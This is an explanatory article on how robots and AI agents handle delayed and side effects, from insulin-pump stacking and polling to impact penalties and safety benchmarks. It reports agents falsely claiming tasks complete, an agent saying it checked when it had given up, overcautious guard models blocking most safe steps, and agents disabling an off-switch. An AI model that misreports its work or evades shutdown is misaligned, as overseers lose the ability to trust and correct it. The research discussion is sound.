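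Looking also takes time, which matters when the chance to act is short. *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (Zhan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested robot agents in simulated tasks such as switching off the heat before milk boils over. In one run, the researchers told the agent that it had 7.1 seconds left, and each of its decisions took 5 seconds. It switched off the heat at once and succeeded. Asking for another image first would have taken two decisions, or 10 seconds.

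Before retrying, the robot has to consider what happens if the first action is still working. Setting an oven to 200 degrees twice is harmless. But if a robot adds a spoonful of salt to a large pot of soup, tests the surface ten seconds later, finds no change and adds another spoonful, both will dissolve and the soup will be twice as salty as intended. With $q = 0.1$, a robot that repeats an action like this when $F(t)$ is 50% will double the effect 82% of the time, and 47% of the time when $F(t)$ is 90%.

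If the first action can be undone, undoing it before trying again prevents this. Undoing it can also be right when failure is unlikely but would be dangerous. If a robot turns on a gas burner and detects no flame, it should turn the gas off and let the air clear before trying again, even if the camera probably missed the flame.

Calling a person makes sense when both mistakes would be serious and the robot has no good way to check. The person needs time to respond, so if food will spoil after 60 minutes and the owner takes 20 minutes to get home, the robot has to call by minute 40, even if the probability of failure is only 18% then.

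### How insulin pumps count what is still on its way

Insulin pumps for people with type 1 diabetes face this problem every day. Insulin keeps lowering blood sugar for hours, so a reading may still be high while an earlier dose is working. A pump that responded to the reading alone would add dose after dose, which doctors call insulin stacking, and blood sugar could fall dangerously low.

Pumps prevent it by estimating the "insulin on board", the amount from earlier doses that is still active. *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* describes a simple version in which this amount declines in a straight line. If a person received 10 units two hours ago and the pump is set to assume that insulin acts for four hours, 5 units remain. The pump subtracts these from the next correction dose, so if it would suggest 6 units based on the reading alone, it suggests 1 instead. Most of Sterman's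 players failed to make the same allowance for their pending orders.

Because a pump makes this allowance for earlier doses, it doesn't have to move and wait, and can act again long before those doses have finished working. According to *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues, 2026), automated systems read a glucose sensor and commonly adjust the insulin every five minutes, and most predict blood sugar 30 to 60 minutes ahead.

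The count depends on the assumed delay. *An Improved PID Algorithm Based on Insulin-on-Board Estimate for Blood Glucose Control* explains that a pump with too short a duration setting treats earlier insulin as used up and delivers more, which raises the risk of low blood sugar. In the example above, a two-hour setting would reduce the count from 5 units to zero. *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas* reports that there is no agreed standard for the duration and that many patients and clinicians enter times that are too short.

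Insulin pumps also differ in which insulin they count as active. Moser, Zaharieva and colleagues (2024), in *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, report that the active insulin shown by the MiniMed 780G includes meal and correction doses but not the steady background supply, while the Omnipod 5 counts all the insulin it delivers. They also warn that the displayed amount doesn't show when insulin acts most strongly, typically one to two hours after a mealtime dose.

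A robot's planner could make a similar omission if it counted only its own commands and ignored the small adjustments a lower-level controller makes between them. For an oven or a chemical bath, those adjustments might add up to more than the commands.

### Looking between tasks, polling and interruptions

The formula assumes the robot is always watching. In practice, a robot that has started a slow process usually turns to something else and doesn't notice the effect until it looks or something interrupts it. This adds a reporting delay to the effect delay.

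*Engagement Process* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. In its simulation, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 cooked while tutoring a student in mathematics. Each tick of the clock corresponded to one token, or word fragment, of tutoring text. Each dish gave a signal when it was ready, and the model then had a limited time to finish it, between 20 and 100 ticks for most dishes.

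The researchers compared ways of detecting the signal. In one, the model received it only after finishing the current tutoring problem, which could take up to 900 ticks. In another, the software checked for signals every 40 ticks (polling). In a third, the signal interrupted the tutoring immediately, and the model chose whether to respond or continue tutoring.

| How the model learned of the signal | Success with one dish | Average delay in noticing, one dish | Success with critical dishes among several |
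|---|---|---|---|
| Between tutoring problems | 26.6% | 225 ticks | 74.5% |
| Polling every 40 ticks | 92.2% | 4.7 ticks | 71.8% |
| Interruption by the signal | 93.8% | 3.1 ticks | 93.6% |

In the 128 cases with one dish, looking only between tasks worked very poorly. Polling and interruption did about equally well, with a difference well within the margin of error.

With three to five dishes at once, polling no longer helped with the critical dishes, which had to be finished within a short window. Li, Cao and colleagues point out that a signal that comes just after one poll goes unnoticed until the next. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model that looked only between problems took about four times as long to notice signals and still did slightly better on the critical dishes. The polling model finished more of the dishes that could be kept warm, so perhaps it attended to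 those at the expense of the urgent ones.

A fourth method responded to each signal with a fixed rule before the model could decide what to do. It saved 91.3% of the critical dishes, nearly as many as interruption did. Learning of the signal promptly therefore seems to have mattered more than letting the model choose the response.

The polling interval plus the response time generally has to be shorter than the time available to act. A poll every 40 ticks can miss a 20-tick window. Zhan and colleagues saw this in a simulated game in which a robot has to hit a mole before it disappears. In one diagnostic run, four of the six moles appeared and disappeared between the agent's observations, even though each decision took only 0.6 seconds and a mole stayed up for 2.35 seconds.

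For slower effects, the concern is more often the resources that checking uses. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 100 tasks on simulated websites, such as telling the user when a share price reaches a certain level. It involved no robots, but the waits lasted up to 40 minutes, longer than in most tests of agents. One version of the agent could only sleep for a chosen time and then check again. The other could call a tool that compared the page's text with an earlier copy every second and consulted the language model only when something new appeared.

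With GPT-5.4 and waits of up to 40 minutes, the sleeping agent completed 56% of the tasks at a median cost of $4.65. The agent with the waiting tool completed 69% at a median cost of $0.48, although it typically reacted 16 seconds later. Most of the sleeping agent's failures came from giving up too early. In a shorter version of the test, it sometimes stopped watching and reported that it had looked and found nothing, which amounts to treating a pending outcome as a failure.

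A robot could use a similar arrangement, in which a cheap sensor detects changes and a vision-language model judges only those changes. The sensor might be a thermometer in the oven or a microphone near the dishwasher. The robot would still need a time-out in case the action fails without producing a change the sensor can detect.

Without a cheap sensor, the robot can still choose when to look. If it looks when 50%, 90% and 99% of successful runs should have finished, a successful run takes 1.6 looks on average. For the jug, those times are steps 33, 42 and 49. The robot will notice the effect with some delay, which hardly matters for clean plates but matters a great deal for milk on a stove.

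### Doing other work in the meantime

A robot that stands still during every wait wastes time it could spend on other tasks. *Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can use that time, with simulated recipes such as burgers and soup. In the asynchronous recipes, the agent can chop lettuce while meat cooks or water boils. It has to finish within 1.5 times the minimum number of steps.

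GPT-4o completed 47% of the recipes without delays and 11% of those with them. It succeeded 16% of the time when it began with the slow steps and 6% when it didn't. Delays explain only part of the gap between the two kinds of recipe, because the recipes with delays were also longer and used more equipment, and more than half of the failures came from breaking a rule that each stove, sink or cutting board holds only one item.

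The agent sometimes mistook a pending outcome for a finished one. It assumed that meat was cooked because it was on the stove, although the simulator has separate states for "cooking" and "cooked". On the three simplest recipes, such misreadings of the kitchen's state accounted for five failures. When the researchers explained the simulator's rules in more detail, the number rose to seven.

Newer systems do much better on these recipes. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (Li, Yan and Mortazavi, 2026) describes a system that gives the model Qwen3-235B a structured record of the kitchen and of the states it has already passed through. The system also shows the model what each available action would lead to and warns it when it is repeating a loop. The model completed 72% of the asynchronous recipes, and 82% when it also had examples of earlier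 successes. The best earlier method reached 35% with the same model.

Some of this help wouldn't be available in a real kitchen, because the software took each action's results from the simulator's rules. Also, in the standard recipes, meat left on the stove always cooks after a fixed delay. The scores therefore measure how well an agent schedules its work around delays, but hardly test whether it can tell when a stove isn't heating.

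### Finding out which action worked

When several actions are pending, a result can arrive without any sign of which one caused it. An advertiser can often trace a purchase to a particular click, but a robot that tightens a leaking joint at 10:00 and applies sealant at 10:10 has no such link to show which action stopped the dripping at 10:15.

Timing gives some indication of which repair stopped the drip. If the two repairs are equally likely to work, the odds depend roughly on how often each takes effect after the delay in question. Suppose 2% of successful tightenings stop a drip in the fifteenth minute, and 20% of successful sealant repairs stop one in the fifth. The odds are then about ten to one in favor of the sealant. This assumes that the repairs work independently, but the sealant may have held only because the joint was tight.

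The robot can avoid the ambiguity by staggering its actions so that the periods when they are likely to finish don't overlap. Nearly all successful jug fills finish between steps 17 and 49, so two similar processes would have to start at least 33 steps apart. This is easy when delays are short, but a robot that staggered two-hour processes this way would get little done.

After a failure, changing one thing at a time is slow because each change takes another full cycle to test. If a dishwasher leaves the plates dirty, the cause may be a blocked spray arm, too little detergent or too cool a program. Testing these separately could take three cycles, or six hours. If the robot corrects all three at once, the owner may have clean plates after two hours but won't know which correction was needed. An owner expecting guests would probably accept that, but a technician responsible for a hundred identical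 machines would want to know the cause.

An untouched comparison case helps rule out causes unrelated to the robot. For example, a laboratory robot can add a nutrient to some tubes and leave similar tubes without it in the same incubator. If the cultures grow equally well in both groups, the nutrient probably made no difference. The tubes should be alike at the start, and choosing at random which ones get the nutrient guards against hidden differences.

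In a simulator, the comparison can be exact. Zhan and colleagues determine how long an agent has to act by continuing the simulation from the same state without further intervention. Nobody can rerun a real kitchen this way, so a robot there needs a second object for comparison or a record of how similar cases developed when nobody intervened.

Other people's actions are the hardest to account for, because the robot may not know about them. Moser and colleagues describe this problem with insulin pumps. People with diabetes often eat a snack before exercise to prevent low blood sugar. The sensor detects the rise in blood sugar but not the snack, so the pump may deliver more insulin, which acts during the exercise, when blood sugar is already falling. For one system, Moser and colleagues suggest entering the snack as a treatment for low blood sugar instead of as a meal, since the system would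 probably deliver insulin for a meal.

If a home robot returns to an oven it switched on and finds it off, its command may have failed, or the owner may have switched the oven off. Switching it on again would be reasonable in the first case but possibly dangerous in the second, so it is worth taking a few seconds to ask the owner first.

### What has to survive the wait

A robot can schedule a check correctly and still fail to carry it out because its software restarts, someone else takes over, or the object has moved. Li, Cao and colleagues suggest that an agent can track unfinished processes and deadlines in its internal state. For waits of hours or days, the agent also has to store that information outside the model's working memory, in a file or database that survives a restart.

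The record needs the action and its start time, the success criterion and its deadline, and the time of the next check. It should also list earlier checks and retries, since a restarted robot with no record of the first spoonful of salt may add another. Clock times are safer than a count of the robot's steps, because the count stops when the computer is off but the soup keeps cooking.

The record must also include the starting state. Some of Maldaner and colleagues' tasks ask the agent to report when a number reaches a fixed value. Others ask it to report when the number has risen by a certain amount, which it can judge only if it remembers the starting value. With the waiting tool, GPT-4o completed 50% of the first kind and 23% of the second. The more capable GPT-5.4 completed 64% of the first kind and 77% of the second, so forgetting the starting value was apparently not its main difficulty.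 These waits lasted ten minutes at most. An agent could easily store a photograph or measurement before acting, so that no model would have to remember the starting state.

A person or robot taking over a task needs to know what the first robot observed as well as what it concluded. Suppose the first robot pressed an oven's switch at 5:00 and the display still showed 20 degrees at 5:10. If it reports only that the oven "is heating", whoever takes over may assume that all is well. Including the times and the temperature lets them see that something may be wrong.

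Li, Yan and Mortazavi tested how well agents cope with unreliable observations by randomly adding items to the description of the kitchen or removing them. On the recipes without delays, their system's success rate stayed at 93% even when this happened every five steps, while a standard agent's fell from 74% to 62%. Their system keeps a lasting map of the scene and updates it with each observation, so a brief error soon disappears.

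That test concerned objects that only seemed to vanish. If somebody moves a tube to another rack overnight, the robot may go back to the remembered position and check a different tube that looks the same. Reading the tube's label before the wait and again before the final check would prevent this mix-up. If the label doesn't match, the robot should keep the outcome pending and look for the right tube.

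## Checking for side effects, including late ones

A success check tests only whether the goal was met, so a robot that washed the plates passes even if it also cracked a glass, left a burner on or loosened a hose. Written constraints help only with harms that someone anticipated.

In simulation, where software can inspect everything, successful runs often turn out to be unsafe. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) limits, among other things, the force the robot applies (200 newtons), how far uninvolved objects move (5 millimeters) and how far a held object tilts (15 degrees). Li, Luo and colleagues report that tabletop policies with success rates above 90% were unsafe by these rules in 18–28% of runs. In RoboCasa, a collection of simulated kitchen tasks, 38–56% of successful runs broke at least one rule. These percentages depend on where the limits are set, and some violations, such as a cup sliding 6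 millimeters, are usually harmless.

Other tests count actual harm. According to the survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), six frontier models controlling a robot arm caused harm in 9% to 77% of tasks in the RoboRisk test. Some tasks involved malicious instructions, so side effects account for only part of the harm.

### When a side effect becomes visible

Some damage happens during the task and leaves no trace in the final scene. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that puts an apple on a stained plate and then wipes the plate. An inspection at the end would show a clean plate, but the apple has already touched the dirt. Only a check before the robot put the apple down would have caught this.

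Hazards left behind are easier to find. A burner still on, water on the floor or an open drawer may not have hurt anyone yet. The robot could spot all three by looking around at the end, and it could usually fix them in a few seconds.

Other harm, such as a leak or spoiled food, develops only later. A good inspection at the end of the task is enough if there is a visible warning. Milk left on the counter is still good when the robot finishes, but anyone who sees it there can predict that it will spoil by the next day. A hose connection that will fail on Thursday may look perfect on Monday, so it needs another inspection later.

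### Precautions and clean-up in IS-Bench

IS-Bench contains 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 safety risks. A vision-language model plans the robot's actions, choosing among 18 skills such as opening, wiping and switching on. Each risk has a safety condition and an action that triggers it. Precautions that must hold before a risky step make up 24.2% of the conditions. For example, the robot must move an electric blender out of the sink before wiping the sink with a wet sponge. The other 75.8% require the robot to correct a hazard after a risky step, by the end of the task at the latest, such as by turning off the stove after cooking.

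Some of the end-of-task conditions concern slow harms. One principle requires the robot to put perishable food in the refrigerator, and another requires it to store chemicals away from food. The simulator doesn't have to model spoilage, because the benchmark checks for a visible sign of the risk, such as food left out of the refrigerator.

Lu and colleagues compared three prompts. The first included only a general reminder to consider hazards. The second included an instruction to list the risks and then plan how to deal with them. The third included the safety conditions themselves. The table shows percentages for three of the models.

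| Model and prompt | Tasks completed | Completed safely | Precautions met | End-of-task conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, general reminder | 78.8 | 42.5 | 30.3 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, list risks first | 75.0 | 52.5 | 62.9 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, conditions given | 66.3 | 58.8 | 100 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o, general reminder | 81.3 | 33.8 | 16.7 | 81.5 |
| GPT-4o, list risks first | 53.8 | 33.8 | 44.8 | 79.4 |
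| GPT-4o, conditions given | 76.3 | 67.5 | 94.1 | 90.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, general reminder | 76.3 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 82.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, list risks first | 56.3 | 33.8 | 51.7 | 82.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, conditions given | 83.8 | 66.3 | 91.2 | 86.2 |

Listing the risks first raised the share of precautions that Gemini 2.5 Pro took from 30.3% to 62.9%. Across all 16 models, the average gain was 19.3 percentage points. The average score on end-of-task conditions rose by only about 4 points, and Gemini's score fell.

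The extra caution also made the models worse at their tasks. Lu and colleagues report that task success fell by 9.4% on average, although the figures in their main table show a fall of about 12 percentage points. GPT-4o's task success fell by 27.5 points, and it completed no more tasks safely than before.

The models probably did better on end-of-task conditions because they had a list of their own past actions. A model that reads "turn on stove" can infer from the list alone that it should turn the stove off. Taking a precaution, however, requires it to detect a hazard, such as a bottle of oil next to the burner. A robot's log is therefore a good starting point for a final inspection, but it won't include water that the robot spilled without detecting it.

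The more capable models met most of the conditions when the prompt stated them, so noticing hazards was a bigger problem than dealing with them.

The percentages for conditions count only the conditions that the robot triggered, so a robot that never manages to turn on the stove can't lose points for leaving it on. The simulation also leaves out some of the most relevant side effects. Nine of the benchmark's 30 safety principles were too hard to express as conditions in the simulator, including drying a wet floor and wiping spills off a wooden countertop. For these, the researchers only asked the models beforehand which hazards they would consider. No time passes in the simulation after the task ends, so a slow harm without a visible warning can't appear.

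### Results for newer models

In *BeSafe-Bench*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) added hazards to household tasks and used the IS-Bench framework to test newer models on them. GPT-5 completed 65.8% of the tasks, 24.8% safely and 41.0% unsafely. The next table shows the percentage of safety conditions that each model met during the task and at its end.

| Model | During the task | At the end |
|---|---|---|
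| GPT-5 | 49.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B Instruct | 9.1 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B Thinking | 20.5 | 57.0 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 9.4 | 45.5 |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 19.6 | 58.4 |

An overseer who saw only the final scenes would rank Qwen3-VL-30B Instruct as the safest of the five models, although it failed to meet nine out of ten conditions during the task. GPT-5 did much better during the task but left more than half of the end-of-task conditions unmet. GPT-5 and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had different tasks, so these results don't show which of them cleans up better.

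Choosing a model based on one such ranking would also be risky. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models alike. Those benchmarks covered other risks, such as misuse and injected instructions, so the finding may not hold for household benchmarks.

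Another approach is to use a separate model for the safety check. In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained small models to judge from an image whether a proposed action is dangerous. They tested these guards on IS-Bench but left out its end-of-task conditions and used only the 59 tasks with precautions. Their results therefore don't show whether such a guard would detect a burner left on after dinner.

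It is hard for a guard model to catch risky steps without also blocking safe ones. As the guard, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 88% of risky steps but let only 43% of safe ones pass. On the researchers' own test scenes, it judged 83.3% of harmless cases risky. The specially trained model with 4 billion parameters let 61.5% of safe steps pass. General models also tended to detect fire, electricity and sharp objects but miss contamination and chemical exposure. Choi and colleagues attribute this to weak causal and temporal reasoning, which suggests these models may miss other slow harms too.

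### Penalizing side effects without listing them

Nobody can list every harm a robot might do. Some researchers have therefore looked for a general penalty that makes an agent avoid unnecessary changes, whatever they are. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward for a step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

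Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the world after action $a_t$, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state. The function $d$ measures how far $s_{t+1}$ is from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets the weight given to that distance. A designer has to choose both $d$ and the baseline.

Krakovna and colleagues' measure is relative reachability, which counts how many possible states of the world the agent has put out of reach:

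$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\bigl(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\bigr)$$

$S$ is the set of all states, and $R(x; y)$ measures how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$. In the simplest version, which ignores how long this takes, $R$ is 1 if the agent can certainly reach $y$ and 0 if it can't. Suppose a vase can be on the table, on the shelf or in pieces. While the vase is on the table, the robot can reach all three states. After the robot breaks it, the robot can reach only the last, so the penalty is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.67. If the robot moves the vase to the shelf instead, the penalty is 0, because the robot can move it back.

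The penalty also grows with the damage. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline, gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. An agent that has broken one would then have no reason to avoid breaking the others.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, which measures how an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each with a reward function $R_i$. The penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ is

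$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \bigl|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\bigr|,$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step. $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could collect for goal $i$, with later rewards counting for less, if it took action $a$ now and then pursued only that goal. The agent's total reward for the step is then

$$R - \lambda\,\frac{P}{N},$$

where $R$ is the task reward, $P$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ plays the same role as $\beta$ above. The scale $N$ is usually the sum of the values $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$.

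Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals, displaying the vase and vacuuming the floor, each worth 10 if it does nothing. Breaking the vase reduces the first to 0 and, because of the shards, the second to 9. The penalty is 11 and the scale is 20, so with $\lambda = 0.67$ the robot loses about 0.37 in reward. It should therefore walk around the vase if the detour reduces its reward by less than that.

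The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what people care about. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, five random goals were enough to produce careful behavior, probably because many goals depend on the same things, so breaking something useful interferes with a lot of them. But the experiments used tiny grid worlds, where an agent could learn the value of every state.

### Compared with what?

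The most obvious baseline is the starting state. It works well when only the robot changes the world, but in a home people eat, clocks move and plants grow. Krakovna and colleagues tested an agent in a simulated restaurant where a sushi dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent took the sushi off the belt when it used this baseline with either relative reachability or attainable utility.

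This problem disappears if the baseline is the world as it would be had the agent never acted, because the customer eats the sushi in that world too. But this baseline can reward the agent for undoing its own work. Suppose a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt, and the robot earns 10 points for taking it off. In the world without the robot, the vase breaks, so every step on which the rescued vase is still whole counts as a deviation. If each deviation loses the robot 1 point and 15 steps remain, leaving the vase off the belt gives it 10 − 15 = −5 points. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks after two steps, it ends up with 10 − 2 = 8 points. In both papers, agents with this baseline put the vase back.

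The third option is to compare with the world in which the agent skipped only its latest step. The agent then pays for each change once, when it makes it, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. Unfortunately, this comparison misses delayed effects. Suppose a robot opens a tap over a plugged sink:

| Step | What happens | If the robot had skipped only this step | Difference in the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
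| 1 | The robot opens the tap. The floor is dry. | The tap is closed. The floor is dry. | None |
| 2 | The robot wipes the table. The floor is dry. | The tap is running. The floor is dry. | None |
| 3 | The robot leaves. The sink overflows and ruins the floor. | The tap is running. The sink overflows and ruins the floor. | None |

The robot never pays for the floor. By the time the damage appears, it is part of the baseline.

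The remedy is to simulate at step 1 what happens if the robot opens the tap and what happens if it doesn't, assuming that it does nothing more in either case. The floor is ruined at step 3 if the tap is opened and stays dry otherwise. The robot can then receive the penalty for the flood when it opens the tap.

Turner and colleagues compared these options, using attainable utility preservation each time:

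| Baseline | Lets other processes run their course | Leaves the rescued vase safe | Leaves the off-switch alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes | No |
| World had the agent never acted | Yes | No | Yes |
| Latest step skipped, no simulation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Latest step skipped, both futures simulated | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The off-switch tests for a delayed effect, because the shutdown that the agent can prevent comes a little later.

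A simulation can miss slow harms if it doesn't look far enough ahead. Turner and colleagues' agents looked nine steps ahead, and Krakovna and colleagues point out that comparing the two futures at a single moment misses anything that happens afterwards. Their formula covers all future steps but gives later ones less weight. If an action puts a state permanently out of reach $k$ steps later, the loss for that state counts as $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a flood two steps away counts almost fully, at 0.98. A leak that starts in a week is 10,080 steps away if each step lasts a minute, and $0.99^{10{,}080}$ is practically zero. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, the leak would count as about 0.36, so a designer who wants a robot to avoid harms a week away has to choose $\gamma$ with that delay in mind.

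Even with both futures simulated, the agent has no reason to clean up after itself. It is penalized for the risk of fire when it switches on a burner. Once the burner is on, skipping a step leaves it on, so switching it off earns no reward or is even penalized as another change. The never-acted baseline does reward switching it off, but it also made agents put the vase back on the belt. One solution is to use that baseline and reward the agent for as long as a good result lasts. An agent that earns points for every minute the vase is safe stops earning them if it puts the vase back, and it still has a reason to turn off the burner.

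### An inspection procedure

A checker inspecting a real home faces the same question of what to compare it with. A photograph from before the task shows the starting state, but comparing the home with it also flags changes the robot didn't cause, such as the owner eating a sandwich. Photographs from before and after each step make it easier to tell what the robot did, but they miss late effects, just as a comparison with skipping the latest step does. The checker can't photograph what the home would look like if the robot had never acted, and can only estimate it, for example from a similar object that the robot didn't touch.

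With these limits in mind, an overseer could have the robot do the following:

1. Record the scene before acting, including places that have nothing to do with the goal. For the dishwasher, this means the floor and the inside of the cabinet as well as the plates.
2. List what the action could affect. The list should cover whatever the robot will move, open, heat, wet or switch on, and whatever is connected to those things, such as a hose or drain.
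3. Check the precautions before each risky step, and inspect everything on the list at the end.
4. Schedule later inspections for harms that may not have appeared yet, and keep the first photographs for comparison.

The list doesn't have to start from nothing. IS-Bench's safety principles work well as a lookup table, because most of them name the action that makes them relevant:

| Action | Check beforehand | Check afterwards |
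|---|---|---|
| Switching on a burner | Nothing flammable is nearby | The burner is off after use |
| Running water | No electrical appliance is nearby | The tap is closed |
| Wiping an appliance | The appliance is off | The cleaning tools are out of the way |
| Putting hot liquid in the refrigerator | The liquid has cooled | The refrigerator door is shut |

A specific list matters because models are poor at searching a home without one. *HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that moved through simulated homes and reported hazards, such as an appliance in a sink or a knife within a child's reach. The best general model scored 34.7% on F1, which combines the share of reports that were correct with the share of hazards found. A person scored 98.0% on a sample of the tasks. The models overlooked hazards, especially objects that might fall and dangers to children, more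 often than they invented them. Special training raised a small model's score from 18.7% to 45.3%.

Those agents didn't know what had changed in the home. A robot with a list and photographs from before should do better, but this is an inference.

The inspection should also produce a precise description of what is wrong. Choi and colleagues gave planners a guard's description of a hazard and asked them for the next action. The actions matched the right remedy 90.4% of the time when the description got both the hazard and the type of risk right, compared with 28.4% when it got both wrong. In one example, a pan's handle stuck out over the edge, but the guard described the pan as a fire risk, which led to a remedy for the wrong danger.

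The dates of later inspections belong in the same lasting record as the robot's pending actions. Li, Fung and colleagues warn that software may drop safety instructions such as "confirm before acting" when it summarizes a long history to save space. It could drop a note to look under the cabinet next Tuesday too.

### Choosing what to inspect, and how often

A robot that inspected the whole house after every wash would do little else. An inspection is worthwhile if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

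$$p \cdot a \cdot L > c$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the side effect, $a$ the chance that the inspection detects it, $L$ the loss that early discovery would prevent, and $c$ the cost of looking. The following numbers are invented:

| Possible side effect | $p$ | $a$ | $L$ | Expected benefit | Cost of looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burner still on | 0.5% | 95% | $2,000 | $9.50 | $0.10 |
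| Water under the cabinet | 0.2% | 90% | $3,000 | $5.40 | $0.50 |
| Chipped plate at the back of a stack | 2% | 60% | $1 | $0.01 | $0.30 |

A chip in the plate is the most likely side effect but the least worth checking for, because finding it early makes almost no difference. The robot should look first for harm that is still growing or that somebody can still prevent.

The same reasoning gives a rough interval for repeated inspections. If a robot looks under the cabinet every $T$ days, a leak that starts at a random time goes unnoticed for $T/2$ days on average. Let $\rho$ be the number of leaks per day and $D$ the damage that a leak does each day. The cost per day is then $c/T + \rho D T/2$, which is lowest at

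$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\rho D}}.$$

If an inspection costs $1, a leak starts once in 1,000 days and each day of leaking does $20 of damage, the robot should inspect every ten days. This assumes that a leak is equally likely to start on any day. If the robot has just moved the dishwasher, a leak is more likely in the following days, so the first inspections should be closer together, for example after the first cycle, the next day and after a week. If this requires many trips, a moisture sensor may be cheaper.

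Both formulas need probabilities that may be unknown at first, and they cover only side effects that somebody has thought of. It is therefore worth inspecting a few places at random, or asking a person to look around now and then, to find problems that the robot would miss if it looked only where it expected trouble.

### Objections to penalties and caution

A penalty for delayed effects can only be as accurate as the agent's model of the future. If the model doesn't include that hoses can come loose, neither simulated future has a leak and the robot receives no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of what happens when the agent does nothing, and so did Turner and colleagues for the agents that handled delays. The exact form of relative reachability also compares every state with every other, and a kitchen with only 30 things that can each be on or off has about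 a billion states and a billion billion pairs. Attainable utility preservation avoids this calculation because the agent needs only the values for its auxiliary goals, but the agent still has to learn those values.

Doing nothing isn't always harmless, so it can be a poor baseline for measuring side effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, it receives no penalty, because the spill makes no difference compared with a crash. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but somebody would have to define the equivalent for each task.

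Caution can also make agents less likely to complete their tasks, as the falling success rates in IS-Bench illustrate. Penalties can have a similar effect. With $\lambda$ above 1, Turner and colleagues' agents never reached their goal, because the penalty for ending the episode outweighed the reward. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to adjust $\lambda$ during use, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. This method would probably work less well for slow harms, because an agent that learns of a leak after a week has used the wrong $\lambda$ all that time.

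Finally, people want some side effects. Krakovna and colleagues rely on the task reward to outweigh the penalty for changes that the task requires, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. This doesn't work for changes that are welcome but not required. If a robot clears a cluttered hallway on its way to the dishwasher, the owner may be delighted, but a comparison with the starting state would count every moved object as a change.

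Attainable utility preservation penalizes even changes that make the agent more able to achieve other goals. Turner and colleagues chose this because disabling its off-switch also makes an agent more able to achieve other goals. A home robot could instead show the owner before-and-after photographs and ask which changes to keep. It would have to leave out trivial changes, such as a moved cup, because few owners would read a complete list.

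## When agents claim success too early

A false success claim is an agent's report that a task is done when it is not. An ordinary failure often prompts somebody to step in, but after a false success claim, the planner moves on to the next step and the owner sees no reason to check.

Researchers measure these claims with two easily confused rates, and an agent can score well on one and badly on the other. The first is the share of success claims that are false, which an owner can use to judge how far to trust a robot that reports "done". The second is the share of failures that the robot reports as successes.

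### Two rates from the same episodes

RUIBench, by Bai and colleagues, provides both rates for two recent agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra. In the benchmark, these coding agents control simulated robot arms by calling tools or writing short programs. The 30 tasks include solving the Tower of Hanoi, setting a table, finding a fake coin with a balance and inserting a graphics card.

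The agent has to decide when it has finished, because reaching the goal does not end the episode. The episode ends when the agent declares the task complete, gives up, or runs out of turns or time. A separate program then determines from the simulator's records whether the task succeeded, and the agent never sees the result.

Claude Code claimed success in 94.6% of episodes and Codex in 91.8%. Of these claims, 26.0% and 21.8% were false. Of the failed episodes, 82.1% and 70.9% ended in a claim. The rates come from 390 episodes per agent, one for each combination of the 30 tasks and 13 ways of commanding the robot. For Claude Code, they correspond to the following numbers per 1,000 episodes:

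| | Agent claims success | Agent makes no claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Task failed | 246 | 54 | 300 |
| Total | 946 | 54 | 1,000 |

An owner should expect about a quarter of this agent's success claims to be false, since 246 of the 946 were (26%). The agent made these false claims in 82% of its 300 failures, so anyone who relies on it to report its failures will miss most of them.

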